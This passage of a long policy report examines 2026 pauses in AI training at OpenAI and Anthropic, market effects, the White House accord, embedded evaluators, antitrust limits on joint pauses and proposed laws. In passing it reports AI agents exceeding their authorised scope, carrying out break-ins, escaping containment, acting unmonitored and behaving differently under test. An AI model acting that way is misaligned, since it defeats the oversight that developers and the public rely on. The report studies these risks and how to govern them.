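| OpenAI's shelved release, planned for October | Gemini 4 models from mid-October | None known |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November to January | Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November | None known by early December |

Google benefited the most from the timing of the pauses. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Neon, ranks first on a coding agent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

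None of this shows that rivals sped up because OpenAI or Anthropic stopped. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days into the September halt, before OpenAI had disclosed it. Google launched Neon 12 days before Amodei revealed the pretraining delay. Both companies must have trained these models well before they could have known about the pauses. Google may have brought Argon's announcement forward by a few days, but it could not have built the model in that time.

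The releases show that competitors didn't hold back finished products to stay level with the developers that paused. In Gan's model, the response that matters is a change in the pace of research, and any such change may not be visible until the next generation of models arrives.

### Customers in the summer

Anthropic's share of spending barely changed during the summer pauses, at least among customers of Vercel, a software company. Vercel runs a gateway to many suppliers' models and publishes monthly spending totals. Anthropic's share there was 65.1% in July, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'* (2026), and 64% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. It had not fallen below 61% since December. But customers had little reason to leave over Anthropic's pause, because the company disclosed it only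 on the last day of August and kept its products on sale.

OpenAI paused RL for a few weeks but still won business soon after with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Two days after Astra joined the gateway, it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models, although it cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first 12 days, it took 7.7% of the gateway's total spending. Claude Fable 5.1, launched two days before Astra at the same price, took 3.7%. OpenAI might have sold more by launching Astra earlier.

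Customers changed models over the summer mainly to save money. Fable 5's share of gateway spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August. Nine in ten teams using it cut back, and many switched to Claude Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token. Anthropic kept those customers because it sold a good alternative, which a developer that gave up agents entirely would not have.

Open-weight models processed 13% of the gateway's tokens in April and 56% in August. They accounted for only 14% of August's spending, so an average token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much that month as one from an open model. DeepSeek's use was already growing in May, two months before the first pause. The shift is therefore better evidence that customers will switch models for a lower price than that they left a company in difficulty.

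### The OpenRouter spending shift

On one Sunday in late 2026, customers of the routing service OpenRouter spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. A month earlier, Google had received about a quarter of what they spent on the two companies' models, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026).

Neon's price and quality are enough to explain much of the change. Google charges 25% less for Neon than Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Neon matched Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 on coding at about half the cost per task, according to Gigazine's *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* (2026). Because Neon costs less per task, spending understates how much work moved. If customers had used only Neon and Opus 5.5 and spent the same amount on each, Neon would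 have done about twice as many tasks.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is unlikely to be why customers chose Neon in late November or early December. A model whose pretraining began in November would have needed weeks or months of training, and then testing, before anyone could buy it, so those customers were comparing Neon with the Claude models already on sale. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, it should lose them in 2027, when its next model arrives later than it otherwise would have. The hold on general releases could matter sooner, if Anthropic has a finished model that would compete better with Neon.

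One Sunday is also a small sample. Many businesses do less work at weekends, so programmers' own projects may make up more of that day's total. Some people try a new model and then return to their old one, and some customers divide their work between suppliers. Gigazine describes an analysis of one user's work over 14 days, which found that Neon was about 30% faster on code-editing jobs and that Opus 5.5 checked and tested its work more carefully. The user therefore plans with Neon and finishes with Opus.

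By other measures, Google appears to have made a real gain, though a small one relative to Anthropic's business. TickerTrends, a market-data company, estimates that annualised revenue from Antigravity, Google's coding platform, rose by nearly 65% in four weeks to $590 million. The increase, about $230 million, equals 0.3% of Anthropic's run rate at the end of October. Antigravity was already growing by about 6% a week before Neon, and grew by 21% a week afterwards.

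Large companies still spend far more with Anthropic. Zonebourse cites an estimate by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses pay for API access to models, compared with 9% for Google. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its estimate also deserves some caution. But the difference is large enough that one day of OpenRouter data shouldn't be taken to represent the whole market.

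Anthropic's share price is an even weaker guide to the cost of the delay. The company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks when Amodei published his essay, so there was little trading history for comparison. A rise could reflect higher revenue, demand for newly listed shares or a good week for technology companies. It could also mean that investors thought the delay would reduce the risk of an expensive accident, or would not affect sales.

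### Six weeks that might be worth three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario supplied Gan's starting figures, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of a six-week delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group suspects its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic postponed one training run while the rest of its research continued.

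The 14-day rule may achieve more, because each new model would have to wait before helping to build the next. If Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the group estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates are very uncertain, and they depend on Anthropic keeping an experimental rule when the pressure to drop it would be greatest.

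If the time horizons of agents double every 3.6 months, a company that made no progress for six weeks would face rivals whose agents could handle tasks about 30% longer. After OpenAI's 11 days, the difference would be about 7%. If Anthropic really lost only three days, it would be about 2%, far too small for a customer to notice.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a full six-week standstill would use up nearly half of its lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese developers. His description and the AI Futures estimate can both be right, since he is measuring the delay to a training run, while the group is measuring the delay to dangerous capabilities, which matters more for the risk.

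Lifland and his colleagues want a far longer slowdown. They would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international agreement. They think it would take many years to make the risk very small. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop on its own if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

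### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its September halt hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It had already reported that its summer security work came at great cost and delayed research. It gave no figure for lost sales from either halt, but it estimated that monitoring, an ongoing expense, takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

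That overhead could eventually slow OpenAI more than the halts did. With a fixed number of chips, a company that needs 20% more computing for each task completes about 17% less work, a loss of about two months' work a year. OpenAI's two-week pause and 11-day halt lasted 25 days in total. The actual loss from the overhead is probably smaller, because OpenAI can buy more chips and does not have to monitor everything. But a rival that skips the monitoring avoids this loss, and its advantage continues after OpenAI resumes training.

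A long delay would be expensive for Anthropic because, according to its share filing, it has $900.9 billion in commitments to honour whether or not a training run starts on time. But six weeks without pretraining doesn't waste that money. The chips can still serve customers, run experiments or post-train existing models, and serving more customers could offset part of the cost.

The staff transfers may set Anthropic back more than the postponed run. More than 100 people who could have made Claude more capable, including some who led capability research, will work on safety instead. One reader of StanislavKrym's post on the essay cites the transfers as evidence that Anthropic is doing more than delaying a model. The same reader thinks safety problems have slowed OpenAI about as much as Anthropic has been slowed. If so, the two leaders may have stayed roughly level while losing some ground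 to Google.

Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's claim that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, but he says that at other times it does not. He adds that circumstances outsiders cannot easily see sometimes force the company to act. The summer pauses fit this description of forced action, since both companies had agents they could not reliably contain. The November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint because, by Amodei's account, nothing had gone wrong.

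### Whether anyone could check

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it postponed anything. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. A third replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Anthropic's stock-market listing is another deterrent, because shareholders could sue over a false statement. These are reasons to believe the delay happened, but they don't show when the run would otherwise have started or how much capability research continued in the meantime.

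OpenAI's repairs are also hard to confirm. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The reviewers had found several weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself decided in October that its systems were safe enough to resume training.

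OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's essay, calls for shared safety standards. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that without such standards a laboratory that slows alone cannot know whether others are doing the same, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI had itself added to this uncertainty by resuming training three weeks before it told anyone outside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", because companies were still deciding case by case when to slow down.

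## Voluntary agreement among AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to pause training in 2026. Over the same months, between July and September, their staff and leaders made three attempts to get the whole industry to act together. Each time, the companies endorsed more than they committed to doing.

### The letter, the essay and the accord

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* quotes the letter's warning of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.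 Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that a day later the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, but it called only for the means to slow down if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Signing it did not commit any company to anything. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which may help explain why the letter called for so little from the companies.

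Amodei went further on Saturday 12 September with his first essay on pacing. He warned that rogue agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the replies over the next nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

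Berkowitz concludes that the industry's leaders had vowed to limit themselves, but the replies he quotes were weaker than that, since none gave a speed, a date or a measure of progress. The only firm promise that day was to allow inspection. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A company that broke this promise would suffer only reputational damage. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, tried to increase that damage by daring both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

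On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its four commitments. Each company will:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems;
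2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

These are real promises, and they cover companies that had promised nothing on 12 September. Under the accord, the companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties and lets companies keep audit results private. Trump called it "morally binding", as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would face no penalty under the accord, though it would risk bad publicity, the president's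 displeasure and perhaps a lawsuit from investors it had misled.

No Chinese developer signed. Nor does the accord stop any signatory from selling more capable agents as fast as it can build them.

### What audits do to the race

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the labs down, because each still gains as much as before from finishing early. Audits can reduce the danger only through safety work. Suppose audits led every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The labs would feel safer going fast, so they would raise capability research from 50% of their computing power to the remaining 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

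Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising capability research to 61%, which would bring the probability back up to 66% and undo about a quarter of the gain.

Even so, the fivefold increase in safety spending lowers the probability by 21 points, slightly more than the 18 points Gan calculates for one lab that almost stops capability research. An agreement that does not limit speed could therefore do more good than one company's restraint, if it raised every company's safety spending enough. The accord sets no spending level, and Gan's model does not measure how well the accord's audits would work.

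The model also leaves out what happens when an auditor finds a problem. Audits would affect speed directly if outside auditors could insist on a halt like OpenAI's in September, but the accord doesn't give them that power. According to the accord, making its steps compulsory by law may one day make sense, but each company would still choose its own speed under such a law.

### Evaluators move in

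Companies have made the most visible progress on evaluators. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model could also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo's business is evaluating models, and it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the July break-in supports its argument.

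Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which would rule out Accenture.

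METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open in the negotiations, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six METR staff have company hardware and office space.

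OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several of them. The table compares some of the terms at the two companies.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings that Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
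| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring systems, plus researchers who can explain them | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

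A company's right to redact an assessment can matter as much as the assessor's right of access, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment showed. At OpenAI, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but says the agreements fall short of what Altman pledged in September. Assessors get the access that each assessment needs, not an employee's general access, and Apollo's team of six will stay for only four months. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which was stronger. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do fulfil the accord, and hopes they will lead to the fuller access Altman promised. Critics, including some former OpenAI safety researchers,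 objected to the terms but had no way to enforce the pledge.

### A race to the top?

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it. The evaluator pledges, which no law required, are good evidence that this can happen. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on the day Amodei made it, and OpenAI signed its agreements 32 days after Anthropic announced METR's access.

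Still, OpenAI had other reasons to bring in evaluators. Break-ins by its own agents had embarrassed it, and by November it had also signed the accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator. Politicians were looking for ways to act before the midterm elections, and Berkowitz suggests that a public show of restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. OpenAI might well have brought in evaluators without Anthropic's example, although perhaps later or with less access for them.

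Holding back products did not spread in the same way. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after it signed the accord. Neither company had promised to delay a release, but agreeing that the industry should slow down did not lead them to hold back finished models. By early December, no rival was known to have copied Anthropic's pretraining delay.

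This is probably largely because hosting an embedded evaluator does a company less commercial harm than delaying a model. The evaluator takes up staff time and learns some secrets, but the company can still sell everything it makes, and hosting one may impress customers, recruits and regulators. A company that delays a model gives rivals time to win its customers. A race to the top could therefore spread better monitoring of agents, stricter test environments or a confirmation step before a purchase. It is much less likely to persuade a second company to stop selling agents because the first one did.

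### Why a joint promise may be illegal

If no AI company will slow down alone, they could all agree to slow down together, but such an agreement could break the law in the United States.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in the Lawfare article *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause would be an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A pact to stop selling agents would probably fit that description even better than a pause in research, since it would take away something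 customers already buy.

Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages and class actions. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the White House approved the agreement and federal authorities chose not to sue.

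The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme called coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

1. An evaluation tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and reduce the risk.
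5. Work resumes when the models meet defined safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little antitrust risk because there is no agreement, but no company can be sure that the others will stop. A formal agreement would give that assurance but risks being illegal per se. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and call the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause effective are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that the companies had an agreement.

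### Legal ways to cooperate

Pauses are only one form of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also lists joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety work and common technical standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. Most such cooperation leaves each company free to build and sell what it likes, so it should be easier to defend than a pause.

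A standards body could write a common test for agents and define what counts as passing. Gan notes that under Justice Department guidance, the rule of reason applies to qualifying joint ventures and standards work. But if the members also agreed not to sell agents that failed the test, that would again raise the question of whether they were restricting output. A law firm Gan cites says that even the accord's plan for regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

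Official guidance could reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors until 2024, and Anthropic asked that year for guidance specific to AI safety. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. Felstead wants the new guidelines to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. Guidance would make federal enforcement more predictable, but it would not stop a state or a customer from suing.

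A government agency could run the tests and announce the pause instead of the auditor. But unless it had legal power to order a pause, the companies would still be choosing to stop together. Legislation is the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at a defined danger threshold, a company that stopped would be following the law, not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead's 2025 paper also suggests statutory protection for safety cooperation, modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research. In June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress was about to require developers to stop.

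### The cartel objection

Antitrust law is strict about such promises because companies may make them to raise profits. Competitors that agree to release fewer products can spend less on research and charge more for what they already sell. Gan's model partly supports this suspicion, because its common rule maximises the labs' joint profits, as a cartel's would, and leaves out what customers lose by waiting years for better AI.

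In the model, though, the labs earn more because a catastrophe is less likely to destroy them and because, at any given level of capability, they devote more computing power to customers. The model also omits the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A government that took that harm into account might want an even slower pace than the labs would choose. Gan does not conclude that an antitrust exemption would be harmless, because his model contains no prices.

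Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture is about incumbents protecting themselves from newcomers. A pause among only the leading companies would instead give smaller companies and open-weight developers time to catch up. The complaint is stronger against rules that apply to everyone, because Anthropic can easily afford embedded evaluators and an independent board committee, but a startup with 20 employees may not be able to. Applying a requirement only above a certain level of capability or computing power would address much of this objection.

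Felstead accepts that regulators are right to distrust agreements among AI companies. He wants a narrow exception for safety, with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion. It might let companies exchange test results through an auditor while prohibiting any discussion of prices or customers. Each company can lawfully slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November, but lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to advise them against accepting Sacks's dare together.

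### Designing a conditional commitment on agents

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back only if named others verifiably do so too. OpenAI's charter contains an early, related promise. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But the passage names no project and no outside judge, so OpenAI can keep competing as long as it thinks no project qualifies.

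In its June essay on a joint pause, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. For AI agents, the trigger could be a test result, such as an outside evaluator finding that an agent exceeds its authorised scope in more than a fixed share of runs. OpenAI used tests of this kind when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Rare failures take many runs to detect. If an agent exceeds its scope in 1% of runs, an evaluator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

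Companies must also specify which activities they promise to stop, because a halt to sales would still allow risky internal tests, and a halt to training would leave existing agents on the market. Companies worried about accidents when customers use agents might begin by limiting sales and tool access, while those worried about automated research would have to limit internal use and reinforcement learning on long tasks.

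It is hard to decide which companies an agreement should include. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply most of the leading closed models, and if a promise took effect only once all three had signed, none would have to go first. But according to Berkowitz, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. That lead is short, so an agreement among the three might give them only some months to repair a dangerous agent. A pause of several years would also have to bind Chinese developers, including those that publish their models' weights.

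Embedded evaluators could do much of the checking, but their present terms aren't quite sufficient. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest RL run, so it might miss a second run elsewhere. To verify a pause, an evaluator would need a complete list of large training runs, records of how the company uses its chips, and the right to tell the other parties immediately when a run restarts. OpenAI's rivals had no such notice in October. The notice could be a yes or no, which would reveal few trade secrets, and no company should be able to redact it.

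An exit rule has to cover success, cheating and competition from outside. Work could resume when the evaluator confirms that the agent passes the test, or on a fixed date unless the parties renew the pause. If one party cheats, the others should be free to restart. Competition from outside is the hardest case. If the promise lapsed whenever an outsider offered a similar agent, a single release by Z.ai or Moonshot could end the arrangement. A narrower rule would let the parties match the outsider's agent but go no further. Customers would then have less reason to leave, and the companies would still hold back their most capable agents.

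## Laws and treaties that would bind every supplier

A voluntary agreement among AI companies binds only those that sign it, while a law can also bind those that would rather race ahead. Customers then have fewer alternatives when one supplier holds back, though how much this matters depends on whom the law covers. A government can regulate frontier developers at home fairly easily, but it has less control over foreign developers, publishers of open weights and the many organisations that deploy agents. Risk can move to any group the law leaves out.

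The table applies this test to enacted laws, a bill in the US Congress, proposals that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, and measures aimed at other countries.

| Instrument | Frontier developers at home | Foreign developers | Publishers of open weights | Organisations that deploy agents | Limit on autonomy or speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, if they offer a model in the EU | Yes, with fewer duties for less powerful models | Mostly those with high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Human oversight of high-risk uses |
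| California and New York frontier laws | Yes | In principle, but hard to enforce | Yes, above the same size thresholds | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The large ones | Only large ones, and hard to enforce | Only large ones | No | Emergency restrictions |
| Amodei's five principles | Yes, including internal use | No, but tighter controls on chips and data centres | Only frontier companies | Existing liability | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and a power to block models |
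| OpenAI's shared standards | Yes, if adopted | Only if they join | Only if they join | No | Limits on capability |
| Chip export controls | No | Yes, indirectly | Slower development abroad, no effect on existing copies | Only those abroad that need restricted chips | Slower training abroad |
| US–China pause with inspections | Yes | China's, but not other countries' | Stops new models from both countries, not existing copies | No | A halt to capability research |

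### Laws already enacted

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, the company must keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

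Publishers of open weights get a partial exemption. A developer can skip the technical documentation and the information for other firms if it publishes the weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. GLM-5.3's MIT licence should qualify, while Kimi K3's stricter licence might not. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the European Commission can also designate smaller models. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token. GLM-4.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 23 trillion tokens, which gives about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. The threshold can therefore miss a capable coding agent. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw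 a model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to limiting agents' autonomy in its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and stop these systems. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign competent staff to this oversight and to keep logs. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. They would cover an agent when it ranks job applicants, but normally not when it repairs software.

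California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. These developers must report critical safety incidents. If their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, they must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send summaries to the state of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

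California's law could slightly strengthen one developer's restraint. If a large developer wrote a limit on agents into its framework, the state could fine it up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earns that much in less than seven minutes at its October run rate. The developer could also remove the limit if it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. So a company could still drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

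Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, but the framework is voluntary. None of these laws limits how fast a company may make its agents more capable.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei's second essay on pacing asks Congress for rules that would limit speed. He argues that it takes only one company backing out of its voluntary commitments to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His five principles are:

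1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help improve future models, and a qualified agency can lengthen the wait.
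5. The government can block the training or deployment of models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep automated research from running out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next. Because the wait covers internal use, it would address a risk that remains when a developer only stops selling agents.

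The AI Futures Project estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland describes these figures as medians from wide distributions. They assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If the rule covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities", as Amodei proposes, a company might avoid some of the delay by releasing many modest updates to its own researchers.

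OpenAI's statement of the same day proposes shared standards that would limit how far superintelligence exceeds people's abilities and require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI says that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the statement builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

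For the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over n tokens is

e^(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI promises to publish its own progress.

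Perplexity suits pretraining but may be a weaker measure of agents, which improve a great deal through RL. A threshold based on perplexity alone might miss most post-training gains like those of GLM-5.3, so the other tests would have to measure what a model can do with tools. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, which is a more direct concern for agents.

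### Who gains and who decides

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, made much the same accusation of regulatory capture as Sacks.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, is meant to spare newcomers. Its strictest duties would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X, accepts that a small laboratory would not face a federal licensing board on its first day.

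But the same thresholds leave out some of the suppliers that customers would turn to. Z.ai's revenue would have to grow nearly fiftyfold from its 2025 level to meet the bill's revenue test. An exemption for small companies, meant to protect competition, also covers those that publish powerful agents. A threshold based on what a model can do would include these companies, but it would also include some startups that the bill exempts.

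The newsletter presents a shortage of licensed assessors as a greater concern. Its hypothetical market has only three qualified firms and nine-month waits. If time horizons kept growing at their recent rate, rivals' agents could handle tasks more than five times as long by the end of such a wait. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office review the assessor market every year, which might reveal a shortage but not end it.

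Le Pogam also objects that the regulator would be a single point of failure, and that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The suspension of Fable 5 in June gives this objection some support, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do what had alarmed the government. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still rather trust the government than companies judging their own products.

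Other critics consider the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The ban would still leave today's agents for sale, including those already involved in break-ins.

### Congress in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought the draft's frontier provisions drew on laws from California, New York and Illinois. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but they could still have regulated what happens after a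 model is deployed.

The July bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. Very large developers would also have to hire licensed organisations to judge whether those frameworks are adequate, including for internal use. The government could impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe were imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency to review the most advanced models itself.

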